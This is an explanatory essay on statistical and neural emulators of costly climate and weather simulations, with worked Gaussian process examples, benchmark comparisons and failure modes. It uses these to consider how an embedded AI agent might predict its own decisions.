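# What emulation of costly simulations teaches about AI systems predicting themselves

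## What is an emulator, and why would an AI system need one of itself?

An emulator is a fast statistical model that predicts the output of a computer program that takes a lot of computing time, and gives a margin of error for each prediction. Scientists build emulators when they need to know what a program would do in far more cases than they have time to run. Emulation grew out of statistical work in the 1980s on the design and analysis of computer experiments, and climate scientists now rely on it.

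An artificial agent can face a similar shortage. If its plans depend on what it will conclude tomorrow or how a later version of it will act, it usually cannot do all of that reasoning in advance, so it has to predict the result. Statisticians know how to check an emulator's error, but it is much less settled whether an agent could check its predictions of itself in the same way.

### A program too slow to run often enough

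The Community Atmosphere Model is the atmospheric part of a widely used American climate model. It divides the air into cells roughly one degree of latitude and longitude across. Clouds, raindrops and turbulence are far smaller than a cell, so the model represents them with simplified formulas. These formulas contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as how fast ice falls, how large an ice crystal must grow before it counts as snow, and how much sea salt enters the air. Eidhammer, Gettelman and colleagues (2024), in *An extensible perturbed parameter ensemble for the Community Atmosphere Model version 6*, varied 45 of these settings. Trying two values of each, in every combination, would take 2^45 runs, or about 35 trillion. They chose 263 combinations, spread across the whole range of every setting, and ran the model for three simulated years on each.

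How long a run takes depends on the model and the machine. *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science* (Acosta et al., 2024) reports speeds from several climate centres. The UK Earth System Model simulated 4.3 years per day on 2,880 processor cores, so three simulated years take about 17 hours. HadGEM3, another British model, simulated about half a year per day at its highest resolution, on 12,000 cores. At that speed, three years take six days and a century takes nearly seven months. The newest models are even more expensive to run. CMIP (2026), the project that coordinates comparisons between climate models, estimates that one kilometre-scale model uses about 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year, which costs roughly €25,000. At that price, 263 runs of three years each would cost around €20 million.

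Climate scientists need more than a few hundred runs to learn which settings drive the uncertainty in a forecast and which combinations of settings the observations rule out. Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs but misses interactions between settings. Finding one combination that matches the observations doesn't help much either, since Eidhammer and colleagues found that many different combinations do. The statistical methods for these questions can require millions of runs. Even a program that takes one second would need 11.5 days to run a million times. At the speed of the UK Earth System Model, a million three-year simulations, run one after another, would take about 1,900 years.

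Emulators fill this gap. According to *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2026), five to ten runs per setting are usually enough to fit a useful emulator, and one fitted to about a hundred runs can then stand in for millions of runs. In *Optimizing Gaussian Process Emulation and Generalized Additive Model Fitting*, Ghosh and Regayre (2025) started from 221 runs of the UK Earth System Model with 37 settings varied, and used emulators to predict the output for a million combinations of those settings. Emulators need less computation partly because they predict less. A run of the climate model produces winds, temperatures and clouds for the whole globe, whereas each of their emulators predicts one quantity in one grid cell for one month. Ghosh and Regayre needed 9,996 emulators to cover Europe for a year.

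### Simulator, run and emulator

*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004), a tutorial for scientists, uses the standard vocabulary. In it, a *simulator* is a computationally demanding program whose output somebody wants. However long its code, it is a function: it takes a list of inputs x and returns an output f(x). A *run* is one execution of the simulator on one list of inputs. An *emulator* is a model that needs much less computation. It is fitted to past runs and gives a probability distribution for f(x) at inputs on which nobody has run the simulator. The middle of the distribution is the prediction, and its width shows how far off the prediction is likely to be.

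O'Hagan sets two requirements for an emulator. At an input where the simulator has already run, it should return the known output with no uncertainty. At any other input, it should give a plausible guess, with a spread that matches how wrong the guess might be. The tutorial illustrates this with a toy function, x + 3 sin(x/2), standing in for a slow program. After two runs, the emulator's best guess is a straight line between them, with wide error bounds. After five runs, the guess follows the true curve and the bounds between the points have almost vanished, though they widen quickly beyond the outermost points. Emulators are usually built with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions.

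An emulator predicts what a simulator will output, not what will happen in the world. If a climate model gets clouds wrong, a perfect emulator of it will get them wrong in the same way.

### A probability for an answer that is already fixed

Putting a probability on f(x) is odd because most of these programs are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Sacks, Welch and colleagues acknowledged this in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (1989), but they still treated the function as if it had been drawn at random from a large collection of possible functions. This let them estimate the error of a predictor that needs little compute.

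O'Hagan defends the step by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness, such as the roll of a die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that is already settled. Bayesian statistics allows probabilities for both, and an emulator's probabilities are epistemic. O'Hagan calls uncertainty about what the program would produce "code uncertainty", and enough runs of the program make it negligible.

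*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a purer example from mathematics, the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes this digit, yet a sensible person gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it requires a reasoner to believe every logical consequence of what it already believes, a property known as logical omniscience. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quoted at the start of a 1967 paper, the statistician Leonard Savage imagines a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. To obey the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

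*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that has not been run, or more briefly, "uncertainty about computations" (Alignment Forum, *Logical Uncertainty*). A climate scientist's code uncertainty fits this definition, though this is a small inference, since O'Hagan does not use the term "logical uncertainty". *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) comes close to making the same inference when it describes numerical methods that assign probabilities to the result of an intractable or incomplete computation.

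The two examples differ in how much known results help predict new ones. Even someone who knows a thousand digits of pi has only a 1/10 chance of guessing a remote digit without computing it. With a climate model, similar settings tend to give similar climates, so knowing the output at 263 combinations of settings helps a great deal in predicting the next. An emulator is only worth building for computations of this second type. We would have to measure whether an agent's own decisions are among them.

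### An agent that cannot hold a full copy of itself

Much of probability and decision theory treats the reasoner as outside the thing it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to show why this matters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include one of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and so could not fit inside her head.

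Size is only part of the difficulty. A program can contain its own source code, as some of the agents that Demski and Garrabrant discuss do, without containing the results of running it. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own code would already know its next action, but a real agent would have to work it out, and running the code to predict the decision means doing the deliberation that the prediction was supposed to avoid. Whether a shortcut always exists is a question for computability theory. The embedded agent is like the climate scientist with the slow program, except that the slow program is the agent itself, so it has to reason approximately about its own computations.

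The natural response is for the agent to use a low-resolution simulation of its own behaviour in its predictions. A reader suggested this in the comments under *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 blog post on the same subject, calling the simulation "Approximate Self". The reader asked whether it would lose too much accuracy, or whether the theory simply doesn't allow approximations. The reader suspected that people already do something like this, as when someone rehearses a difficult conversation by imagining what a "reasonable person" would say, without simulating their own brain. According to another comment in the thread, the agent would then need to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which is where logical uncertainty becomes relevant.

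That comment identifies a gap but doesn't fill it. An Approximate Self is useful only if the agent has some idea of how approximate it is. A self-simulation that is right nine times in ten is a good guide to many decisions and a poor guide to a few, and the agent needs to know which. Unlike a rough sketch, an emulator comes with a stated error that can be checked.

"Low-resolution simulation" can also mean two different things. One is a simplified version of the agent's reasoning, with the same kinds of steps but fewer of them. The other is a model that skips the steps and learns from past results what they tend to produce. Neil Lawrence, who teaches machine learning at Cambridge, describes emulation in the second sense, as a model learning the effect of a simulation's rules without computing each step. His *Emulation* compares this to learning how stones and water behave by watching them,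 which reuses computation the universe has already done, instead of deriving their behaviour from physics. An agent with a record of its own decisions could likewise reuse deliberation it has already done.

More detail does not always make a better model. Lawrence recalls a Formula 1 engineer whose race simulation estimated the chance of overtaking from the cars' speeds. After it produced a bad recommendation in one race, the engineer added a special case for a rival driver who would have moved aside for the team. Similar additions followed. Each made the simulation look more realistic, but its performance got worse because the details were much harder to specify correctly than the original formula. The accuracy of an Approximate Self may therefore depend less on its resolution than on whether that resolution suits the question.

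### How the two problems line up

Emulation and self-prediction correspond term by term. A *self-model* here means the part of a system's beliefs that assigns probabilities to the system's own actions.

| Emulation | In the climate example | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, f | The atmosphere model | The agent's full deliberation |
| Run | Three simulated years at one combination of settings | A past decision that the agent has observed |
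| Emulator | A statistical model fitted to the 263 runs | The agent's self-model |
| Input, x | The 45 settings | The situation the agent faces |

O'Hagan wrote about scientific software, and Demski and Garrabrant about the theory of rational agents, so the pairing in the table is an inference from the two, not a finding of either. The pairing still holds when an AI system chooses its outputs partly at random, as many do. O'Hagan points out that a program with random elements becomes deterministic once the seed of its random number generator counts as an input. An agent that does not know the seed in advance can still predict how often it would give each answer.

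An agent could use a self-model in several ways. The use closest to ordinary emulation is predicting the agent's own output, such as whether it will solve a problem it has not yet tried. Here the simulator is the agent itself, unchanged since the past runs, and only the input is new.

Predicting a successor, meaning a later system that the agent builds, trains or becomes, is harder because the recorded runs come from the old system. The agent needs grounds for trusting that its successor will use its abilities to pursue the same goals, but Demski and Garrabrant do not think it needs to foresee every action. Similarly, a traveller can plan a route through an unfamiliar city before arriving and work out the individual steps on the spot.

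Savage's bettor has to decide whether a computation is worth doing at all. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar agent, which mostly relies on inaccurate models that take little computation and must judge when to switch to a better one. Scientists with an emulator face this choice whenever they can run the simulator one more time and must decide which inputs to run it on.

The correspondence may fail in three ways. First, a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Emulating the atmosphere model doesn't change its output, but an agent that learns of a prediction about itself can act on it. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, road builders see a map of their unfinished road and build so as to prove it wrong. Second, the system changes over time, so last year's decisions may have come from what is in effect a different program. Third, situations have no obvious measure of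 distance. O'Hagan's method depends on nearby inputs giving similar outputs, and it is easy to tell how close two values for the speed of falling ice are. But two requests to an AI system can differ by a single word and call for opposite answers.

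## How does a Gaussian process predict a computation that has not been run?

A Gaussian process predicts a simulator's output at one input from its outputs at others, assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. The user runs the simulator at a few well-spread inputs and chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are expected to correlate. The user then calculates a normal distribution for f(x), the output at an untried input x, from the kernel and the known outputs. The standard deviation of this distribution serves as the error bar.

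Sacks and colleagues treated a fixed function as if it were random. *Module 2* of Sacks and Welch's (2014) course on computer experiments illustrates this with a vast collection of curves, any of which might be the true function before the first run. Each run eliminates the curves that miss its output. The remaining curves agree at the runs and differ between them. Their average is the prediction, and their spread gives the error bar. Two short formulas give the average and the spread exactly, without anyone having to draw the curves.

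### Choosing the first runs

The first runs should cover the whole region of interest. O'Hagan prefers well-spaced points to random ones, which bunch up in some places and leave gaps in others. A common design is the Latin hypercube. For 50 runs, the designer divides each input's range into 50 equal slices and places the runs so that each slice contains exactly one run. A Latin hypercube can still cover the region poorly, for example if all 50 points lie along a diagonal. To avoid this, O'Hagan generates about 100 Latin hypercubes at random and keeps the one whose closest pair of points is farthest apart.

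With many inputs, no practical number of runs can fill the input space. A box with 25 inputs has 2^25 corners, about 33.5 million, and 200 runs could cover only one in 168,000 of them. Emulation can still work because simulators rarely respond strongly to all their inputs. If only five of the 25 matter, the runs behave like 200 points in a five-dimensional box, which O'Hagan considers dense enough. A Latin hypercube suits this situation well because, after the user drops the other 20 inputs, each of the remaining five still has exactly one run in every slice of its range.

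### Choosing a mean function and a kernel

The mean function m(x) is the best guess at the output before any runs. Many users subtract the average output and then set m(x) to zero. O'Hagan often makes m(x) linear in each input and estimates the slopes from the runs (*Uncertainty in Computer Models*, lecture slides). A good mean function leaves less variation for the kernel to describe, but in O'Hagan's experience simple ones work best.

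The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. Sacks and Welch say that for a continuous function, the correlation should be 1 when the two inputs are the same, high when they are close and low when they are far apart. A valid kernel must also be positive definite, meaning it never implies a negative variance for a weighted sum of outputs. Some similarity measures that look reasonable fail this condition. For example, rounding all the small correlations down to zero will usually break it.

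The most popular choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. It gives a correlation of 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. Curves drawn from it are extremely smooth. The Matérn family has an extra setting that controls roughness. Small differences between kernels can matter a good deal. In *Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression* of the textbook *Surrogates* (2020), the statistician Robert Gramacy shows that changing the squared exponential kernel's exponent from 2 to 1.9 barely alters a plot of the kernel but puts sharp turns in the curves drawn from it.

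Users can also combine kernels, because the sum or product of two kernels is itself a kernel. One might describe a slow trend and another a seasonal cycle. Statisticians have also designed kernels for inputs that are categories instead of numbers.

### Conditioning on the runs

Suppose the simulator has run at n inputs. Let y be the list of outputs and m the list of prior means at those inputs. K is the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of runs, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between a new input x and each run. By the definition of a Gaussian process, the unknown output and the n known ones are jointly normal. The standard rule for conditioning one part of a joint normal distribution on the rest then gives:

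- mean: m(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m)
- variance: k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

The mean starts from the prior guess and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the runs' outputs and that guess, y − m. The term k(x) gives more weight to runs closer to x. The matrix K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so two runs at nearly the same input share the weight that one alone would get. The variance starts from its prior value and falls by the amount the runs explain.

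For a worked example, take one input, a prior mean of zero, the kernel exp(−d²/2), and two runs, f(0) = 0.2 and f(1) = 0.8. The runs are one unit apart, so their correlation is exp(−1/2) = 0.6065. The weights w₁ and w₂ on the two runs are the entries of K⁻¹k(x), which means that they solve two equations:

- w₁ + 0.6065 w₂ = the kernel value between x and the run at 0
- 0.6065 w₁ + w₂ = the kernel value between x and the run at 1

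| | x = 0.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the runs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 2 |
| Kernel values, k(x) | 0.8825 and 0.8825 | 0.0111 and 0.1353 |
| Weights | 0.5493 and 0.5493 | −0.1123 and 0.2034 |
| Mean | 0.5493 × 0.2 + 0.5493 × 0.8 = 0.549 | −0.1123 × 0.2 + 0.2034 × 0.8 = 0.140 |
| Variance | 1 − 2 × 0.5493 × 0.8825 = 0.0305 | 1 − (−0.1123 × 0.0111 + 0.2034 × 0.1353) = 0.9737 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.99 |

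Halfway between the runs, the prediction is 0.55, slightly above the average of their outputs, 0.5. Under this kernel, curves tend to bend back towards the prior mean of zero, so a curve through two positive points usually arches between them. A 95% interval extends from about 0.21 to 0.89.

The runs provide very little information at x = 3, lowering the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.99. The run at 0 gets a negative weight there, because a lower value at 0 would mean a steeper rise towards x = 1 and so a higher value beyond it. Farther out, the prediction returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, their values before any runs. Gramacy points out that a fitted polynomial can behave much more wildly outside its data. Still, the wide error bar at x = 3 mostly reflects the user's prior, and it is right only if the prior standard deviation of 1 was right.

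At x = 0 the weights are 1 and 0, so the formulas return exactly 0.2 with zero variance, which meets O'Hagan's first requirement for an emulator.

### What the error bar assumes

The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the second run had returned 8 instead of 0.8, the prediction at x = 0.5 would have been 4.5, and the standard deviation would still have been 0.17. An output of 8 is eight standard deviations from the prior mean, which is strong evidence that the kernel is wrong. But with the kernel fixed, the error bar depends only on the inputs chosen for the runs, so a wrong kernel can produce wrong predictions with small error bars.

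Users therefore estimate the kernel's settings from the runs, usually by choosing the values that make the observed outputs most probable. The simplest setting is an overall scale τ², which multiplies the kernel. With a prior mean of zero, its estimate is yᵀK⁻¹y/n. For outputs of 0.2 and 8, this gives τ ≈ 7.0, which widens the standard deviation at x = 0.5 from 0.17 to 1.2. Gramacy's chapter gives a similar example, with eight runs of a sine wave whose amplitude was five times what the kernel allowed for. The predictions were nearly perfect, but the true curve fell outside the 90% interval at both edges until Gramacy estimated the scale.

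The length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly correlation fades with distance, is harder to estimate. Writing the kernel as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the two runs of the worked example give these predictions at x = 0.5:

| Length scale | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The prediction hardly changes across the three length scales, but the stated error changes by a factor of 13. The two runs give little help in choosing a length scale, because the probability density of their outputs differs by less than 20% across the three.

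More runs usually help, but Gramacy gives an example where 40 noisy observations still leave a wide range of plausible settings. The true curve combines a large wave with a small, fast ripple. With a short length scale, the Gaussian process fits the ripple as signal, while with a long one it attributes the ripple to noise, and both explain the data fairly well. Using only the single best setting can then "grossly underestimate uncertainty". A Bayesian analysis can average over the plausible settings, but this takes more computation. The user can also make some new runs and check whether the outputs are as close to the predictions as the emulator's uncertainty estimates imply.

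With several inputs, a Gaussian process predicts better when each input has its own length scale. Gramacy tested this on a standard function with seven inputs, of which three had curved effects, two had straight-line effects and two had none. After 200 noisy observations, the typical error was 1.11 with one shared length scale and 0.65 with seven separate ones. The estimated length scales were short for the three curved inputs and long for the other four. A long length scale lets an emulator discount an input that doesn't matter, but it can also mean that the input has a straight-line effect.

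The emulator can discount inputs only if they are expressed in suitable coordinates. O'Hagan notes that if the output depends on the sum of 15 inputs, it appears to respond equally to all of them, so the emulator cannot discount any. Replacing the 15 inputs with their sum would make the problem one-dimensional, but someone first has to discover that the output depends on the sum.

### Noise, jumps and changing roughness

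Some programs give different outputs when they run twice on the same input. To handle this, the user adds a small number g, called the nugget, to each diagonal entry of K. The emulator then smooths the outputs instead of passing through them. With g = 0.1 in the worked example, the prediction at x = 0 becomes 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.29 for the underlying curve, even though a run at that input returned 0.2.

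A nugget can be useful even when the program is deterministic. *The role of the nugget term in the Gaussian process method* (2010) notes that users may add one to keep the computer's inversion of K numerically stable. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, recommend estimating a nugget by default, because the kernel is nearly always somewhat wrong. They tested this on a smooth wave with one narrow dip, using ten randomly placed runs, and repeated the test 100 times. The intervals should have contained the true curve over 90% of the input range. Without a nugget, they fell more than ten percentage points short in three quarters of the trials, and in the worst trial they contained the curve over 6.5% of the range. With an estimated nugget, average coverage was close to 90%. The advantage was much smaller on two better-behaved functions, where average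 coverage without a nugget was already about 87%.

An emulator that follows this advice no longer reproduces known outputs exactly, so it fails O'Hagan's first requirement. That seems a reasonable trade when the alternative is a badly overconfident error bar. The trade is plainly right for another of Gramacy and Lee's examples, a program that seeds a random number generator with its input and adds the resulting number to a smooth function. The input fully determines the program's output, but the numbers added at different inputs are unrelated to each other.

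A nugget cannot correct a kernel that is systematically wrong. The kernels described so far are stationary, meaning that the correlation between two outputs depends only on how far apart the inputs are. But a simulator may be flat in one region and steep in another, as in the simulations Gramacy discusses of a rocket booster re-entering the atmosphere. A stationary kernel uses the same length scale in both regions, so the error bars tend to be too wide in the flat one and too narrow in the steep one.

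Jumps in a program's output are even harder to predict. Many environmental models contain switches that replace one equation with another when a quantity crosses a threshold. A standard emulator smooths over the jump and predicts intermediate values that the program never produces. O'Hagan remarks that this could bring the emulator closer to reality if nature has no such jump, but the prediction is still wrong about the program's output.

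Two extensions of the method deal with such functions. A treed Gaussian process divides the input space into regions and fits a separate model in each, so it can place a boundary at a jump. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another, which in effect stretches some parts of the input space and compresses others. Both have more to estimate and take longer to fit. They also need enough runs to reveal where the behaviour changes, and the user has few runs.

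### The cost of the matrix

Fitting a Gaussian process in the standard way means factorising K, which takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². In *Chapter 9 GP Fidelity and Scale* of *Surrogates*, Gramacy timed one factorisation for 2,000 runs at about a second. With cubic scaling, 20,000 runs would take about 17 minutes, and estimating the length scales can require hundreds of factorisations. This is manageable for a climate scientist with 263 runs, but for an agent with a record of a million decisions, a single factorisation would take about four years.

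Most approximations reduce the computation by ignoring some of the connections between runs. The crudest keeps only an informative subset of the runs. Inducing-point methods summarise all the runs with a few hundred artificial ones. Local methods fit a small Gaussian process around each new input, using only the runs near it. They are fast and work well when the function's roughness varies, but their predictions may jump as the set of neighbours changes.

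Another approach uses a kernel that is exactly zero beyond a chosen distance. Gramacy found that when only 5% of the entries in K were non-zero, the factorisation time fell from one second to 0.06 seconds. However, the emulator no longer captured long-range trends, and in a small example its predictions became too wiggly and its error bars too wide. Adding a flexible polynomial as the mean function fixed most of this. The Vecchia approximation puts the runs in order and treats each output as depending on only a few of the earlier ones. It does very well in recent tests.

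### How Gaussian processes compare with other emulators

Rumsey, Gibson and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) compared 32 emulators on 60 test functions and 40 real datasets in *All Emulators are Wrong, Many are Useful, and Some are More Useful*. Fourteen were Gaussian processes or approximations to them. The others included regression trees, splines, neural networks and a baseline that ignored the inputs. The test functions had between 1 and 100 inputs, and some had jumps or were constant. The real datasets came from fields such as climate modelling, epidemiology and nuclear physics, and each held between 138 and 22,229 runs.

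Each emulator was scored with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which measures the quality of the prediction and its error bar together. The calculation uses many random draws from the emulator's distribution for an output. The score is the average distance between a draw and the true output, minus half the average distance between two draws. A lower score is better. For an emulator that gives a single value with no spread, the score is the size of the error.

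If the true output lies one unit above the predicted mean, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.60. An overconfident one, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 0.94, and a very vague one, with a standard deviation of 10, scores 2.38. Rumsey and colleagues rescaled the outputs to have a variance of 1, so the baseline's expected score is 1/√π, or about 0.564.

On noise-free functions with 1,000 runs, Gaussian processes took the top four places by average rank. Three were full versions and the fourth used the Vecchia approximation. With 5,000 runs, the full versions were too slow to include, and the Vecchia version came first. It also did well on the real datasets, with the lowest score in 57.8% of the tests against the other fast methods.

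When Rumsey and colleagues added noise equal to a tenth of the output's variance, the Vecchia version's average rank worsened from 6.0 to 12.1, and Bayesian projection pursuit regression took the lead. This method adds up flexible curves, each a function of a weighted sum of the inputs. It searches for useful weighted sums as it fits, which a standard Gaussian process does not do.

No method scored best in every test, and 26 of the 32 scored best in at least one. The deep Gaussian process had a middling average rank of 11.8 but often scored best by a wide margin on functions whose roughness changed from place to place. Rumsey and colleagues advise trying at least one emulator from each broad family before choosing.

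The comparison mostly used default settings, and tuning could change the rankings considerably. Rumsey and colleagues also helped develop several of the emulators, including the projection pursuit method, which could have biased the comparison, though they published the code for repeating the tests. Bias is less of a concern for the lead of Gaussian processes on noise-free problems, because that result went against their own methods. But all the test functions took a list of numbers and returned a single number, so the comparison is weak evidence about inputs such as written requests.

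### A kernel over an agent's own situations

The formulas do not require the inputs to be numbers. An agent could in principle apply them to its own past decisions, with the situations as inputs and a numerical measure of each decision as the output, such as the amount it offered in a negotiation. It would need a kernel that measures how similar any two situations are. The emulation literature does not discuss this case, so the requirements for such a kernel are inferred from how kernels behave elsewhere.

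The kernel would have to measure similarity by the features that affect the agent's decision. Two requests that differ only in the sender's name should usually count as almost identical, while two that differ only by the word "not" should usually count as far apart. If the decision depends on a combination of features, such as the total risk of a plan, the agent has the same problem as an emulator of a function that depends on a sum of 15 inputs. The agent could estimate which features matter from its past decisions, as emulators estimate length scales, but only if its descriptions of those decisions already included the right features.

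The kernel would also have to allow for rules. An agent that never spends more than £100 without permission will treat £99 and £101 quite differently, but a smooth kernel would predict something in between. An agent that can state its rule may have an advantage over a scientist with an unfamiliar program, because it can put the boundary in the right place before making any decisions near it. If the agent chooses partly at random, the kernel also needs a nugget, probably one that varies, since some decisions are closer calls than others.

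For some computations, such as the digits of pi, the right kernel is zero between any two different inputs. Every entry of k(x) is then zero, so the formulas return the prior mean and variance no matter how many digits the agent has computed. An agent that used a smooth kernel with a long length scale would put narrow error bars around digits it could not predict, and computing more digits would narrow them further unless it changed the kernel.

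## How do neural emulators work, and where do they go wrong?

A neural emulator is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. Unlike a Gaussian process, it doesn't need someone to choose a kernel. Fitting it means changing the weights gradually until its outputs come close to those of past simulation runs. A climate emulator has between a million and a billion weights, none of which has a physical label, according to Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*.

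Neural networks can handle problems too large for a Gaussian process. One network can output every grid cell at once, whereas Ghosh and Regayre needed thousands of separate emulators. It can also learn from far more runs, because the time for each pass through the data grows in proportion to the number of runs, while a Gaussian process's training time grows with the cube of that number. A basic network gives a single answer with no error bar, though statisticians can add one with guarantees.

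### Predicting the final output or the next step

In the direct design, the network maps the inputs directly to the final output. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari, 2025) describes an emulator of this kind, which takes the rise in global average temperature and produces monthly maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. To produce a month in a world two degrees warmer, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages until a plausible month remains, without simulating the decades in between. New noise gives a different plausible month, so repeated use gives a spread of outcomes like that from many runs of the climate model. This design relies on the assumption that global temperature alone determines the range of regional climates, which Bouabid and colleagues call an oversimplification because it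 ignores where emissions occur and how the climate's past affects its present.

In the stepwise design, the network learns only how the system changes over a short interval. The user gives it the current state, then feeds each output back in as the next input. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, advances six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network can cover ten days in ten steps.

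The stepwise design gets more training examples from each long simulation. A century-long run provides about 146,000 examples of a six-hour step but only one example of the state a century after the start.

### Speed and accuracy

AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). That figure leaves out training and the physics-based system that most AI models still need to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, the forecast's starting point. For climate, Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, used a stepwise emulator called ACE2 to generate 10,560 years of weather.

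Neural weather models are usually tested against forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs what many meteorologists consider the leading physics-based model. ECMWF issues a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast, a later model that produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) quote both figures in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested a newer model, WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, its CRPS, a score that rates a prediction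 and its spread together, was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble (lower is better).

Most of these weather models are not strictly emulators, because they predict the weather rather than a simulator's output. They are trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so they can avoid some of the mistakes that an emulator of ECMWF's model would copy. ERA5 has errors too. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the data that ECMWF's forecasts start from, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

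Bouabid and colleagues' network is an emulator in the strict sense because it learned from the output of climate models. An agent that learned from a log of its own decisions would also be an emulator. Both can fail in the ways described below.

### Small errors compound

When a network runs on its own output, each step starts with the errors of the steps before it. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error δ. After n steps the total error is δ(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). Over the 40 steps of a ten-day GraphCast forecast, the total is about 10δ if a is 0.9, 40δ if a is 1, and 443δ if a is 1.1. A test of one step measures δ, but a small change in the factor a affects the total far more than a small change in δ does.

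Part of this growth would occur even in a perfect emulator, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. The rest comes from the network. It was trained on real states of the atmosphere, but after a few steps its inputs are its own slightly wrong outputs, and its training data may not include examples of how to correct such errors.

Pantiukhin and colleagues describe two models that went wrong over long runs. NeuralGCM solves the equations of air flow and uses a network for processes too small for its grid. In their first runs, one version broke down after about four months, or some 2,900 hourly steps, because the network amplified disturbances in the high-altitude winds. They halved six columns of weights that update those winds and added a correction for air pressure, and the model then ran for 5 to 11 years without breaking down. Pangu-Weather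 drifted slowly, and after 60 daily steps its forecasts were 2.09 degrees too cold on average. If the drift was even, each step cooled the forecast by about 0.035 degrees, which would be easy to miss in a one-day forecast.

ACE2's behaviour over one step was also a poor guide to its behaviour over a year. Pantiukhin and colleagues measured how changes to the model's weights altered a six-hour forecast. They used the results to write down 41 predictions about year-long runs, and 12 of them came true.

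Some long runs stay stable. Another climate emulator, DLESyM, ran for 1,000 years with almost no global drift, and Paciorek and Cooley's 10,560 years came from runs of 22 years, or about 32,000 steps, each. But a stable emulator can still settle into the wrong climate, because a factor a below 1 only keeps the error bounded.

Training an emulator to minimise average squared error can blur its forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 20 or 30 degrees, with equal probability. A forecast of 25 always has a squared error of 25. A forecast of 30 is right half the time, but its average squared error is 50. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast 25, a temperature that never occurs. On a weather map, storms and heatwaves are smoothed into their surroundings, and the blurring gets worse as the future becomes less certain.

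FuXi, a model from Fudan University, uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) found a sharp loss of detail between day 10 and day 11, just after the third network takes over. In most parts of the world, FuXi's forecasts for days 10–15 varied 25–75% less than the real weather. A direct network trained on squared error would blur its predictions in the same way. Bouabid and colleagues' emulator is less likely to, because it generates one possible month at a time instead of averaging over all of them.

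### Networks extrapolate poorly

Extrapolation means predicting at inputs unlike those in the training data. A Gaussian process with a well-chosen kernel at least has wider error bars there, but a basic neural network's output doesn't indicate that the prediction is less certain.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested how well neural networks extrapolate. For every patch of land and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the years on which most of the networks had trained. They then found every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than the physics-based model HRES at most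 forecast ranges, and all three networks, including Pangu-Weather, predicted wind better. On the records alone, HRES beat all three at almost every range. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The pattern was the same for 2018.

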